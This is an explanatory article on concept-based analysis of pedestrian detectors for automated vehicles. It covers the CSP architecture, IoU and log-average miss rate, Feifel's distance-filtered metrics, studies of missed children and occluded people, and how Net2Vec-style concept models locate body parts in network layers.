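# Concept-based analysis of neural networks that detect pedestrians for vehicles

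## What is a pedestrian detector, and what is a concept inside it?

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence score. An automated vehicle's software uses these boxes to plan a path and apply the brakes, so a person the detector misses is in danger unless another sensor detects them. The network learns from images in which people have marked the correct boxes. During training, it forms internal features, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Concept-based analysis connects these features to things a person can name and mark in a picture, such as a head, an arm or a leg. Engineers can then check what the detector has learned, in addition to measuring how often it is right.

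### From the camera image to the boxes

CSP, described in *Center and Scale Prediction* (Liu, Hasan and Liao, 2019), is an easy detector to follow because it has few parts. For every spot in an image, it predicts whether the centre of a person lies there and how tall that person is. An example input is a street scene 1,024 pixels high and 2,048 wide, the format of CityPersons, a common benchmark of labelled street images.

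CSP first extracts features by passing the image through a backbone, a general-purpose image network (here ResNet-50) already trained to classify photographs. Each layer slides small filters over its input and outputs an activation map, which is a grid laid over the image with a vector of features in every cell. Maps from early layers have fine grids and locate things precisely, while maps from deep layers are coarser but contain more information about what those things are. CSP resizes three of the deeper maps to the same grid and stacks them. *Adapted Center and Scale Prediction* (2020), a follow-up to CSP, reports that the stacked map has 256 by 512 cells with 768 numbers in each, which another layer reduces to 256. Each cell covers a patch of four by four pixels, but its numbers depend on a much larger area around that patch, called the cell's receptive field.

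Three small output branches, called prediction heads, take this grid as input. The first gives each cell a score between 0 and 1 for being the centre of a person. The second predicts the person's height (as a logarithm), and the width is always 0.41 times the height, as in the benchmark's labels. The third corrects the centre's position within its cell, because the grid's four-pixel steps are too coarse for an exact box.

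Suppose a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall in the image. The box is then 41 pixels wide and covers about 25 by 10 cells. Several cells near the middle of the body score high, and each produces a box. The detector removes the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it strongly, and repeats this with the rest. The remaining boxes and their scores are the output. In a crowd, this can also delete the box of a real person standing half behind another.

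Training adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of the errors in its centre scores, heights and position corrections. No term in that sum concerns heads or legs, so if the network has features for them, it is because they help to find centres. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained the network to look for the top or bottom of each person instead of the centre. On Caltech, another benchmark of driving video, the miss rate rose from 4.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent for the top and 6.5 per cent for the bottom. They suspected that the centre works best because the network can draw on the whole body from there, but miss rates alone cannot confirm that.

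### When a box counts as a hit

Scoring a detector requires a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two boxes share by the area that they cover together:

IoU = shared area / (area of box 1 + area of box 2 − shared area)

Suppose the labelled box is 41 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 31 × 100 = 3,100 pixels and together cover 5,100, so the IoU is 0.61. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the box counts as a hit. If the error is 15 pixels instead, the shared area falls to 2,600 pixels, the combined area grows to 5,600, and the IoU drops to 0.46. The benchmark then counts the pedestrian as missed, even though the box still covers most of the person.

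A box like that produces two errors at once. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defines a false negative as a labelled box that no detection matches at an IoU above 0.5. A false positive is a detection that matches no labelled box, or only one that a better detection has already taken. The miss rate follows directly:

miss rate = false negatives / (false negatives + labelled pedestrians found)

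With a lower confidence threshold, a detector finds more pedestrians but also raises more false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding number of false alarms. Benchmarks therefore report a log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings from one false positive per hundred images to one per image. By this measure, CSP reached 11.0 per cent on CityPersons in 2019, counting only pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and at most 35 per cent hidden. The best detector in Feifel's comparison reaches 8.7 per cent. The miss rate also depends heavily on the IoU threshold. On Caltech, CSP's miss rate rises from 4.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 to 28.8 per cent at 0.75.

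Feifel objects that these averages give every error the same weight. He gives priority to clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres, which he takes as the distance an automated vehicle needs to brake from 30 km/h. Among the false positives, he separates badly placed boxes around real people from "ghost detections", which have no person near them. He also shows a state-of-the-art detector that finds a pedestrian directly in front of the car but misses the same pedestrian after he adds speckled noise to the image. One can see from the boxes that the detector failed, but has to examine its features to find out why.

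### What "head" means inside the network

Each feature vector in an activation map is a point in the layer's latent space, which has one dimension per feature, 256 in the example. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, reviewed more than thirty methods that search latent spaces for human ideas. She defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe and that someone can use to label an image or part of one. This covers weather, whole objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. In a pedestrian detector, the interesting concepts are mostly the ones missing from the output. For example, the detector returns boxes only for persons, so finding out whether it represents heads internally requires a test.

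The test needs images in which someone has marked the heads. An engineer runs them through the detector, keeps the activation maps of one layer, and trains a concept model on them: a small, simple model that predicts from the features of a cell whether the cell lies on a head. The detector itself stays as it was. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, used about the simplest form there is, a weighted sum:

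p(head) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the feature vector of the cell, w is a list of weights, one for each feature, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. As an example with three features instead of 256, let w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −2. A cell with z = (2, 0, 1) gets 1.5, which σ turns into 0.82. This is above 0.5, so the cell counts as head. A cell with z = (0.5, 1, 1) gets −1.75, which σ turns into 0.15, so it does not count as head. The method applies the same weights to every cell of the grid to produce a coarse mask of the heads in the image, then enlarges the mask to the size of the photograph.

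The weights w form the concept vector for "head", which is a direction in latent space. The further a cell's features lie in that direction, the higher the concept model scores the cell for "head". Other methods use a point instead, usually the centre of a cluster of head cells, and measure the distance from a cell's features to that point.

The concept model is deliberately small, with 256 weights and one constant, so it can hardly learn to recognise heads by itself. If its masks fit the heads in new images, the detector must already compute most of what distinguishes heads from everything else. A bad fit is harder to interpret. The layer may hold no information about heads, or it may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. The grid may also be too coarse. The head of our 100-pixel pedestrian is perhaps 13 pixels tall, which is about three cells in a grid with four-pixel steps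 and less than one in a grid with sixteen-pixel steps.

### Heatmaps and concepts

A more familiar way to explain a network is the heatmap, which colours each region of an image according to how much it contributed to one particular output. For a detected pedestrian, the colour might concentrate on the head and shoulders. But the heatmap would not show whether the network has learned what heads are or reacts to any dark round shape against a bright background. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) criticises heatmaps in general for marking the relevant regions without explaining what happens inside the model.

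Concept analysis addresses that gap. Schwalbe's review calls heatmaps local, since each one applies to a single image, and concept vectors global, since each one applies to a layer across all images. An engineer can use the head vector to learn that the layer represents heads and to see where it registers one in a new image. The vector alone doesn't show that the detector used this information to produce a box, because a layer can carry information that hardly affects the final output.

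Some recent work combines the two kinds of result. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) traces individual detections by YOLOv6, a newer detector, back to the internal feature maps that contributed most. For each of these maps, it then presents the training images that activate the map most strongly, together with a heatmap for that feature alone. The detected objects are cars, but the procedure is not specific to them.

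### Probing a finished detector, or building a readable one

The head example was a post-hoc analysis, which examines a trained detector without changing it. This suits a manufacturer that already has a detector it trusts, and each further concept requires only some labelled images and a few hundred weights. However, the analysis can fail to find a concept, because ordinary training does not ensure that a network represents heads separately in its latent space.

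For that reason, Feifel builds an inherently interpretable detector, in which part of the reasoning uses concepts by design. He starts from the CSP layout and adds vectors for body parts, which the network learns during training. Extra terms in the training objective pull the features of the same body part together and push those of different parts apart. The detector then marks a spot as an arm because the features there lie close to the arm vector, and an engineer can verify that by measuring the distance. This approach requires retraining with body-part labels, and the manufacturer has to establish the new detector's accuracy from scratch.

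Two papers from 2026 continue in this direction, though pedestrians are not their main subject. *PIEDet* (2026) builds into the detector a comparison with prototypes (learned feature vectors that represent typical examples), so that the detector outputs the explanation together with the boxes. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) falls somewhere between the two approaches. It uses concepts for shape, colour and surroundings to explain why an object seen from above was labelled "car", but relies on a conventional detector such as YOLO to find the object first.

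### What engineers want it for, and where it came from

One use is inspection before release. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) wrote down the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person, and scored images by how well a detector's boxes and concept masks together obey it. Engineers can then inspect the images with low scores, and compare two detectors by their average scores over a test set. The same rule can serve as a runtime monitor on the road, warning of a possible false negative when the concept masks show a head and an arm where the detector returns no person. Engineers also hope to use concept results as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its purpose. Each of these uses is more demanding than the last, because a false lead during inspection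 takes up some of an engineer's time, a false alarm on the road may cause needless braking, and weak evidence in a safety case may help to put an unsafe vehicle into traffic.

These methods come from image classification. In 2017 Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, matched single filters of a network to labelled concepts. In 2018 Net2Vec, by Fong and Vedaldi, and TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, used weighted combinations of features instead. The weighted sum for "head" above derives from Net2Vec. These experiments used small images, typically 224 pixels square. In 2021 Schwalbe, then at the car supplier Continental, still knew of no application to large object detectors, so she included one such detector, Mask R-CNN, in her tests. Part of her funding came from KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), a German consortium project that received money from the federal economics ministry and aimed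 to build a safety argument for pedestrian detection. The project also produced SynPeDS, a set of computer-generated street scenes on which Feifel trained detectors. He published his first prototype-based and concept-based designs in 2021.

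## Why is a detector harder to explain than an image classifier?

An image classifier takes a photograph, usually with a single object near the middle, and returns one list of scores, such as 0.9 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". A detector returns any number of boxes, each with a position, a size and a score, and many of the objects are small or half hidden. In *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) described research on explaining detectors as still scarce compared with the work on classifiers, though they also counted a steep rise in publications since 2022.

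### Many boxes, and several numbers for each

CSP scores all 131,072 cells of its grid for every street scene. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) count 163,206 candidate boxes for an image of only 640 by 480 pixels in RetinaNet, which evaluates every position of a dense grid. Faster R-CNN first selects 1,000 promising regions and continues with those. The detectors discard nearly all of these candidates before the output. Each remaining one needs its own explanation, because a heatmap for "person" over the whole image would mix up everyone in it.

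Each box also combines several results. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, draws one heatmap for the class score and one for each of the box's four coordinates, so a street with twenty pedestrians would need a hundred heatmaps. In one example, a detector puts a single box around several chairs, and the coordinate heatmaps spread over all of them, which explains the bad box. Concept analysis has the same difficulty. In CSP, the features that indicate a person's centre need not be the ones that determine the height, so "leg" could matter for one and hardly at all for the other.

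The reliability of such heatmaps also depends on the detector. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tested explanations of the class and of the box separately on three detectors. The explanations for EfficientDet-D0, the newest of the three, passed more checks than those for SSD and Faster R-CNN.

### Correct boxes that disappear

Non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes, runs after the network and follows a fixed rule. It has no learned features to analyse, yet it can cause a miss by itself. For example, the labelled box for the 100-pixel pedestrian from before is 41 pixels wide. The network might produce one box 5 pixels too far to the right with a score of 0.8, and another 15 pixels too far with a score of 0.9. The closer box has an IoU of 0.78 with the label, enough to count as a hit, while the other box's IoU of 0.46 is too low. Because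 the two boxes have an IoU of 0.61 with each other, suppression at the usual threshold of 0.5 keeps only the higher-scoring box, which is the badly placed one. The benchmark then records a miss, even though the network had produced a box that would have counted as a hit.

Miller and colleagues attribute this kind of miss to the scores, since better boxes should score higher. They describe four other ways a detector can miss an object. There may be no candidate box close enough to it, or a later stage may shift a good candidate away from it. The classifier may also label it as background or as another kind of object, though the last mistake is impossible in a detector that has only a pedestrian class. In their tests, errors that looked like bad placement in the output came mostly from the classifier, so an engineer who judged by the boxes would often have fixed the wrong component. The mix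 of causes also differed between benchmark photographs and images from robots, so a diagnosis made on one dataset may not hold on another.

### Small people in a large image

The size of a pedestrian in the image follows from the camera:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × height in metres / distance in metres

Assume a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a person 1.7 metres tall. At 40 metres, this person is 2,000 × 1.7 / 40 = 85 pixels tall. The head takes up about an eighth of that, or 11 pixels. The number of grid cells it covers depends on how far the layer has reduced the image:

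| Distance | Person | Head | Head in cells, image reduced 16 times | Head in cells, image reduced 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 340 pixels | 43 pixels | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| 20 m | 170 pixels | 21 pixels | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 40 m | 85 pixels | 11 pixels | 0.7 | 2.7 |

At 40 metres, a cell of the coarser grid mixes a pedestrian's head with part of the shoulders or the wall behind, so a concept model may fail at that distance even if the network recognises heads well at close range. Classifiers rarely have this problem because the object fills much of the picture.

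Many detectors, including SSD and EfficientDet, handle the range of object sizes by predicting from several activation maps, with fine maps for small objects and coarse maps for large ones. As a pedestrian walks towards the car, the detection can therefore move from one map to another. Each map has its own latent space, so an engineer needs a separate vector for the concept "head" in each. Schwalbe's 2021 experiments examined whether one vector can work for heads of all sizes within a single layer.

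Most of the image is background. The box of the person at 40 metres covers about 3,000 of the 2.1 million pixels in a CityPersons image, or 0.14 per cent. On the finer grid, the head covers about nine of the 131,072 cells. A concept model that predicted "no head" everywhere would be right for more than 99.99 per cent of the cells, but its IoU would be zero. The share of correct cells is therefore almost useless for judging a concept model for small body parts.

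### People behind cars and other people

CityPersons labels enclose the whole body, including any hidden parts. For a person behind a parked car, the centre of the box may lie on the car's bonnet, so CSP has to give a high score to a cell whose patch of the image shows only the car. The evidence for the person is higher in the image, within the cell's receptive field. Both "car" and "person" are therefore defensible answers to which concept the cell represents.

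In a crowd, it is hard to tell which person a body part belongs to. A concept mask can show an arm inside a box, but the arm may belong to a neighboring person. A badly placed box can therefore satisfy a rule such as "a box with an arm in it contains a person."

### A missed pedestrian leaves nothing to explain

Heatmap methods start from an output and work back to the image. When a detector misses a pedestrian, which is the error that matters most for safety, it produces no box or score for these methods to start from.

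When a detector misses an object, an engineer can supply the missing output by hand. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduced D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image and measures how well the detector's boxes still match a given target. That target can be the labelled box of the missed object. For a missed backpack, the resulting heatmap marked the straps, which suggests that the network had learned something relevant but not enough. According to the paper, an empty heatmap suggests that the network hasn't learned the necessary features. But D-RISE uses only the network's outputs, so the features might exist in an earlier layer and be lost in later ones.

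*DExT* instead takes the candidate box closest to the missed object. In its example of a missed motorcycle, this box had a score of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5, and the heatmap marked the tank and the throttle.

Both methods require knowing that the object was there, which is possible on a labelled test set but not on the road. Activation maps have an advantage because the network computes them for every cell, whether or not it produces a box. The runtime monitor described earlier depends on this.

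### What the standard score leaves out

Before anyone can explain misses, they have to count them, and the usual count hides a lot. Written as a formula, with MR(f) for the miss rate at f false positives per image and nine values of f in equal steps on a logarithmic scale (0.01, 0.018, 0.032 and so on up to 1), the log-average miss rate is

LAMR = exp( (1/9) · Σ ln MR(f) )

Suppose detector A misses 10 per cent of pedestrians at all nine settings. Detector B misses 40 per cent at the three strictest settings, which allow the fewest false alarms, 10 per cent at the next three and 2.5 per cent at the last three. Both have a log-average miss rate of exactly 10 per cent. But a vehicle runs at one setting, and if its makers can tolerate very few false alarms, B misses four times as many pedestrians as A.

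The average also covers only some of the pedestrians. The main CityPersons score is for the "reasonable" subset, defined by the height and occlusion limits given earlier. Feifel built a baseline detector on the CSP layout. With a backbone called HRNet, it scored 8.8 per cent on this subset and 41.6 per cent on people of the same heights who are more than 35 per cent occluded. F2DNet, a detector from 2022, scored almost the same on the reasonable subset, at 8.7 per cent, but 32.6 per cent on the heavily occluded group.

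The subset can even exclude someone in great danger. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2022) shows a group crossing the street directly in front of the car. The benchmark ignores one of the closest people in the group because it considers only the height and visible share of each labelled box, not the distance to the car.

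### Feifel's filtered metrics

Feifel's alternative sorts the labelled pedestrians by distance and visibility. The 24-metre zone mentioned earlier is the foreground, and the background extends from there to 48 metres, his braking distance from 50 km/h. He leaves anyone further away out of his main metrics. The formula is

braking distance = 2 m + 4 m + v² / (2μg) + v · t

with 2 metres as a margin, 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car, speed v, a friction coefficient μ of 0.3 (a slippery road), gravity g and a processing time t of 0.4 seconds. He rounds each of the last two terms up to a whole metre. These values actually give 22 and 45 metres, and 22 is the figure in the workshop paper, so the limits are approximate.

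The workshop version used a pedestrian's height in the image as a substitute for distance. The limit was 190 pixels, the height of an adult at 22 metres, so a child 1.1 metres tall would have counted as foreground only within about 14 metres. Feifel's thesis corrects this by using the actual distance.

A pedestrian counts as occluded if objects in front cover more pixels inside the bounding box than the pedestrian does. Feifel applies this test separately to things such as cars and trees and to other people. Pedestrians who aren't occluded under either test count as "clearly visible". This label is generous, because such a person can be almost half hidden by a parked car.

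For a group P, such as clearly visible people in the foreground, the filtered miss rate at confidence threshold c is

MR_P(c) = missed pedestrians in P / all pedestrians in P

The filtered log-average miss rate, FLAMR, is the geometric mean of MR_P over nine thresholds. At each threshold, the detector comes as close as it can to one of the nine standard numbers of false positives per image without exceeding it. If a detection could match either a clearly visible person or someone hidden behind that person, Feifel assigns it to the visible one.

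A second version counts only ghost detections against the limit. To find them, Feifel removes two milder kinds of false positive. A scale error has its centre in nearly the right place, within 20 per cent of the labelled box's width and height, but is the wrong size. A localisation error is any other false positive with an IoU of at least 0.25 with some labelled box. The remaining false positives are ghosts. The box that was 15 pixels off in the example above would count as a localisation error. Because ghosts are rarer than false positives overall, the detector can run at lower thresholds before it reaches the same limits, and it misses fewer people. The ghost version therefore gives lower percentages for the same detector, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

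Feifel evaluated his baseline with four feature extractors on the 500 validation images of CityPersons (all values in per cent):

| Feature extractor | LAMR, reasonable subset | FLAMR, visible foreground | Ghost version, visible foreground |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 10.9 | 3.53 | 1.56 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 10.6 | 4.57 | 2.30 |
| MDLA | 9.6 | 3.75 | 2.61 |
| HRNet | 8.8 | 1.49 | 0.13 |

HRNet, by far the largest of the four detectors, has the best result in every column. Among the other three, those that do better on the standard score do worse on the ghost version. When Feifel retrained the detectors and selected the best training state by the new metrics, the ghost version fell to 0.08 per cent for HRNet and 0.82 per cent for FPN-ResNet-50.

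These small percentages need caution. The metric concentrates on the right people, but the group contains only 416 of them, too few for a fine ranking. One missed person is 0.24 per cent, so the gap between 1.56 and 2.61 per cent amounts to four or five people. A mean of 0.08 per cent is possible only if the detector missed nobody at some of the nine settings. Zero has no logarithm, so the evaluation must have replaced it with some small number. Feifel also selected the training state using the same images on which he reports results.

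### Which pedestrians detectors miss

In the same evaluation, HRNet's filtered miss rate for clearly visible people rises from 1.5 per cent in the foreground to 3.9 per cent in the background. Occlusion has a much stronger effect. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27 per cent of the largely occluded pedestrians in KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, but only 3 per cent of the visible ones. The occluded people were also further away, at 16.9 metres on average against 13.2, but that difference can hardly explain a ninefold gap in miss rates.

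Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, compared 21 possible causes of failure across six detectors, using synthetic and real street scenes. He judged that 16 of them mattered. The strongest were occlusion, the entropy of the image region (roughly, how irregular its pixel values are), the sharpness of the person's outline and the proportions of the bounding box. He ranked them by inspecting correlation plots, so they remain possible causes, and the ranking doesn't separate those that tend to occur together.

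The largest recent study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), examines how miss rates vary with which parts of the body are hidden. It tested eight detectors, including CSP and three versions of YOLOv12 (2025), on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset records whether each of 17 body points, such as the left knee, is visible on each person. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a point on the lower body was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 percentage points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

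The data don't show that detectors rely on legs and make little use of heads. When an ankle is hidden, the knee usually is too, so the 21.1 points measure the effect of a car or wall in front of the legs, not that of a single hidden joint. The dataset also counts an eye as hidden when the person faces away from the camera, and the detectors found people seen from behind slightly more often than people seen from the front. The small value for the head therefore includes many people whose heads were in plain view. Finding out whether a detector uses heads requires examining or changing its features.

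The detectors also missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in a walking pose. They missed people seen from the side, as a car's camera sees someone crossing the road, 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front. All these differences had the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people taller than 110 pixels, so small images of distant people don't explain them. The miss rates themselves depend heavily on the threshold. The smaller YOLOv12 model without special training on pedestrians missed 5.9 per cent of people with no threshold and 62.0 per cent at a threshold of 0.75.

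*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) gives the most detailed numbers on darkness, age and skin tone. Li, Chen and colleagues labelled people in 8,311 images from four datasets and tested eight detectors, using only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. On average, the detectors missed 18.8 per cent of adults by day and 37.7 per cent at night. For children, the rates were 41.3 and 63.2 per cent, although the night images contained only about 70 children, judging by the published percentages. The detectors missed men and women at almost equal rates by day, but at night they missed 36.6 per cent of the women and 33.2 per cent of the men.

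Across all images, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults. The gap was significant for every detector, and it could be large even for a generally good one. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 5.2 per cent of the adults but 26.1 per cent of the children. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found higher miss rates for children in all 24 methods that then led the Caltech benchmark.

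Li and colleagues suspect that size is the reason, since children have smaller boxes, as do missed pedestrians in general. But they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so the reason may also be that the detectors saw too few children in training. Finer images could help with the first problem, and more training pictures of children with the second. The benchmark's 50-pixel minimum height also makes children and adults harder to compare. With the camera assumed above, the benchmark includes an adult of 1.7 metres up to 68 metres away, but a child of 1.1 metres only up to 44 metres.

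The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues measured average miss rates of 30.2 per cent for light-skinned people and 29.7 per cent for dark-skinned people on the one dataset with suitable labels, which includes 789 people with dark skin. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study of only two detectors, by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), which found precision 2.8 per cent lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. The direction of the skin-tone gap seems to vary with the detector and the measure, but every detector that Li and colleagues or Brandão tested missed children more often than adults.

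## How are body parts located inside a trained detector?

A concept model can test whether a detector has learned what a leg is, which miss rates can't show. It does this by predicting legs from the detector's activation maps. In a 2021 study, Schwalbe made the technique work for body parts and applied it to a large object detector.

### From labelled legs to a mask

Engineers train a concept model for "leg" on several thousand images, each with a mask that labels leg pixels 1 and all others 0. Because the detector never changes, they need to run each image through it only once and can then train any number of concept models on the stored activation maps.

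The concept model is the same kind of weighted sum as in the "head" example. Engineers implement it as a 1×1 convolution, a filter that covers a single cell of the grid. With the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant −1, a cell with the activations (1.2, 0.3, 0.8) gets the score

2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.5

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns this score into a confidence of 0.82 that the cell lies on a leg. If the next cell has activations (0.4, 0.6, 0.2), its score is −0.7 and its confidence is 0.33.

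The method enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph before it applies σ. Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between two cell centres with values that change evenly from one centre to the other. If the centres are 16 pixels apart, the score in the example falls from 1.5 to −0.7 over that distance and reaches zero after about 11 pixels. At that point the confidence is 0.5 and the mask ends. The position of this edge depends on only two cells, so the masks are rough at their borders.

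Training compares the predicted masks with the labelled ones and adjusts the weights in small steps. Schwalbe trained each concept model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the training images each time, and the scores hardly varied.

### Scoring the masks

Intersection over union works for masks as it does for boxes. Set IoU adds up the areas over all test images before it divides:

set IoU = sum of the overlaps / sum of the combined areas

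Suppose the leg of a nearby person has 1,000 labelled pixels, and the concept model marks 1,000 pixels, 800 of them correctly. The overlap is 800 pixels and the combined area is 1,200, so the IoU is 0.67. In a second image, a distant leg has 20 pixels, and the concept model marks 20 pixels somewhere else, so the IoU is zero. The average of the two images is 0.33, but the set IoU is 800 / 1,240, or 0.65. The set IoU can therefore be good even when the concept model fails completely on distant people. Schwalbe calculates the set IoU for batches of images and averages the results, which reduces this effect.

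Separate scores for near and distant people would reveal such a failure, but they are hard to compare because the same edge error in pixels lowers the IoU more for small body parts. Suppose every mask from the concept model is four pixels too large on each side. For a square label 40 pixels wide, the IoU is 1,600 / 2,304, or 0.69. For a square label 8 pixels wide, it is 64 / 256, or 0.25.

### Single filters and combinations of filters

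Each filter in a layer produces one feature per cell, so the simplest possibility is that one filter responds only to legs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) searched for such filters. They assembled Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each filter, they found the value that it exceeds in only 0.5 per cent of all cells, then compared the regions above this value with the labelled masks. They counted a filter as a detector for a concept if its IoU over the whole dataset was above 0.04, a very low threshold.

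Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters are the right place to look for concepts. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they replaced the 256 features in each cell with 256 random mixtures of them. This mixing was a rotation of the latent space, which loses no information, so a network that reverses it in the next step produces exactly the same output. But the number of different concepts that had their own filter fell by 80 per cent.

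Training evidently aligns some concepts with single filters. The experiment also shows that searching through single filters can miss concepts that the layer still represents. A weighted sum of all the features avoids this problem. If a rotation Q changes the features z to Qz, the weights Qw give the same score, because (Qw) · (Qz) = w · z.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) combined filters by giving each one a weight for each concept. They kept the thresholds from Network Dissection, so each filter contributed either its full weight or nothing. In AlexNet, the weighted combination was at least as good as the best single filter for 76 to 92 per cent of the concepts, depending on the layer. They also found a filter that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows alike, so it could not identify any of these animals by itself.

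Object parts remained a weak point. Their scores peaked when Fong and Vedaldi used only eight filters and fell when they added more. Extra filters can't remove information, so the decline must come from the training. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that training becomes less stable with more weights to adjust, especially for small parts. When a single filter beat the combination, the concept usually had fewer than 100 training images or covered less than 1 per cent of the image on average. Both methods remained in use for comparison. For example, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compared its own concept vectors with Network Dissection, Net2Vec and a version of Net2Vec with 16 filters.

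### Why Net2Vec failed on object parts

Net2Vec's average set IoU for object parts was below 0.05. Schwalbe reproduced this result and pointed out that a concept model can achieve it by marking the entire image. The overlap is then the whole body part and the combined area is the whole image, so the set IoU equals the share of pixels the part covers. If legs cover 4 per cent of the pixels, a concept model that marks every pixel scores 0.04 without having learned anything about legs.

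Her main changes concerned the training. Net2Vec used a loss (the error that training tries to reduce) that judged each pixel separately and gave extra weight to the rare pixels on the body part. Schwalbe replaced it with the Dice loss, which judges the mask as a whole:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 · Σ (label × prediction) / (Σ label + Σ prediction)

The sums run over all pixels. A perfect mask has a loss of 0. If legs cover 4 per cent of the image, marking every pixel as leg gives a loss of 0.92, so the concept model can reduce the loss substantially by finding the legs. For masks of zeros and ones, the fraction in the formula equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so reducing the loss raises the IoU.

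Schwalbe also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, from stochastic gradient descent to Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. She raised the basic step size from 0.0001 to 0.001 and adjusted the weights after every 8 images instead of every 64. Five passes through the training images were then enough, compared with 30 in Net2Vec.

Schwalbe (2022) also dropped the thresholds on the activations, because calculating them requires holding all the activation maps in memory at once. Her dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, reports that this changed the results by less than 0.01 per cent.

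The dissertation also mentions that Net2Vec's published code left the usual logarithm out of the loss. Without it, pixels with confident but wrong predictions barely affect the next adjustment, because σ is nearly flat there. A concept model that marks the whole image could easily get stuck doing so, which may explain part of the failure.

Schwalbe chose the optimiser first, then the batch size and step size, and finally the loss, so her experiments don't show the separate effect of each change. But they show that the low scores came from how the concept models were trained. AlexNet and VGG16, a classifier from 2014, had not changed, and concept models trained with the new settings located body parts in them where the earlier ones had failed. A low score alone is therefore poor evidence that a network has no representation of a body part.

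### Making masks from keypoints

Drawing masks of body parts by hand takes a lot of work, so for her main experiments Schwalbe generated them from Microsoft COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked points such as shoulders, elbows and knees. She drew arms and legs as lines between these points, eyes as dots, and hands and feet as dots at the wrists and ankles.

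The lines and dots had a width of 2.5 per cent of the person's height in the image. For someone 1.7 metres tall, this is about 4 centimetres, much thinner than a leg. A concept model that marked a whole leg 12 centimetres wide would have an IoU of about 0.35 with such a line. Some of the low scores for limbs may therefore be due to the labels.

To set the width, Schwalbe needed each person's height in pixels, even if only part of the body was visible. She estimated it from the lengths of limbs and other distances between the points, using typical proportions from drawing guides, teaching material and archaeology. Each rule has the form

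h = s · l + c

where h is the height of the body, l the length of the limb, and s and c are constants. If the limb is l′ pixels long in the image, the height in pixels is

s · l′ · h / (h − c)

with h set to 1.7 metres. (The paper's printed version of this formula leaves out the factor s.) As an illustration, assume s = 2.4 and c = 0.6 metres for the thigh. A thigh 30 pixels long then implies a person 2.4 × 30 × 1.7 / 1.1 = 111 pixels tall. A limb that points towards the camera looks too short, so Schwalbe calculated the height from every available limb and kept the largest result.

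Schwalbe's dissertation estimates the error at about 10 per cent in either direction, based on a manual inspection. However, the rules assume standard adult proportions, so they overestimate children's height and make their masks too large. The labels are therefore less reliable for children, whom detectors miss especially often.

### How well the networks represent body parts

With these masks, Schwalbe compared two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, with Mask R-CNN, a 2017 detector that also outlines each object. She trained concept models for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes on several layers of each network. She judged the results convincing, except for hands and feet in the classifiers. The deeper layers generally gave the best masks despite their coarse grids, so body parts seem to be fairly complex concepts that a network builds up over many layers.

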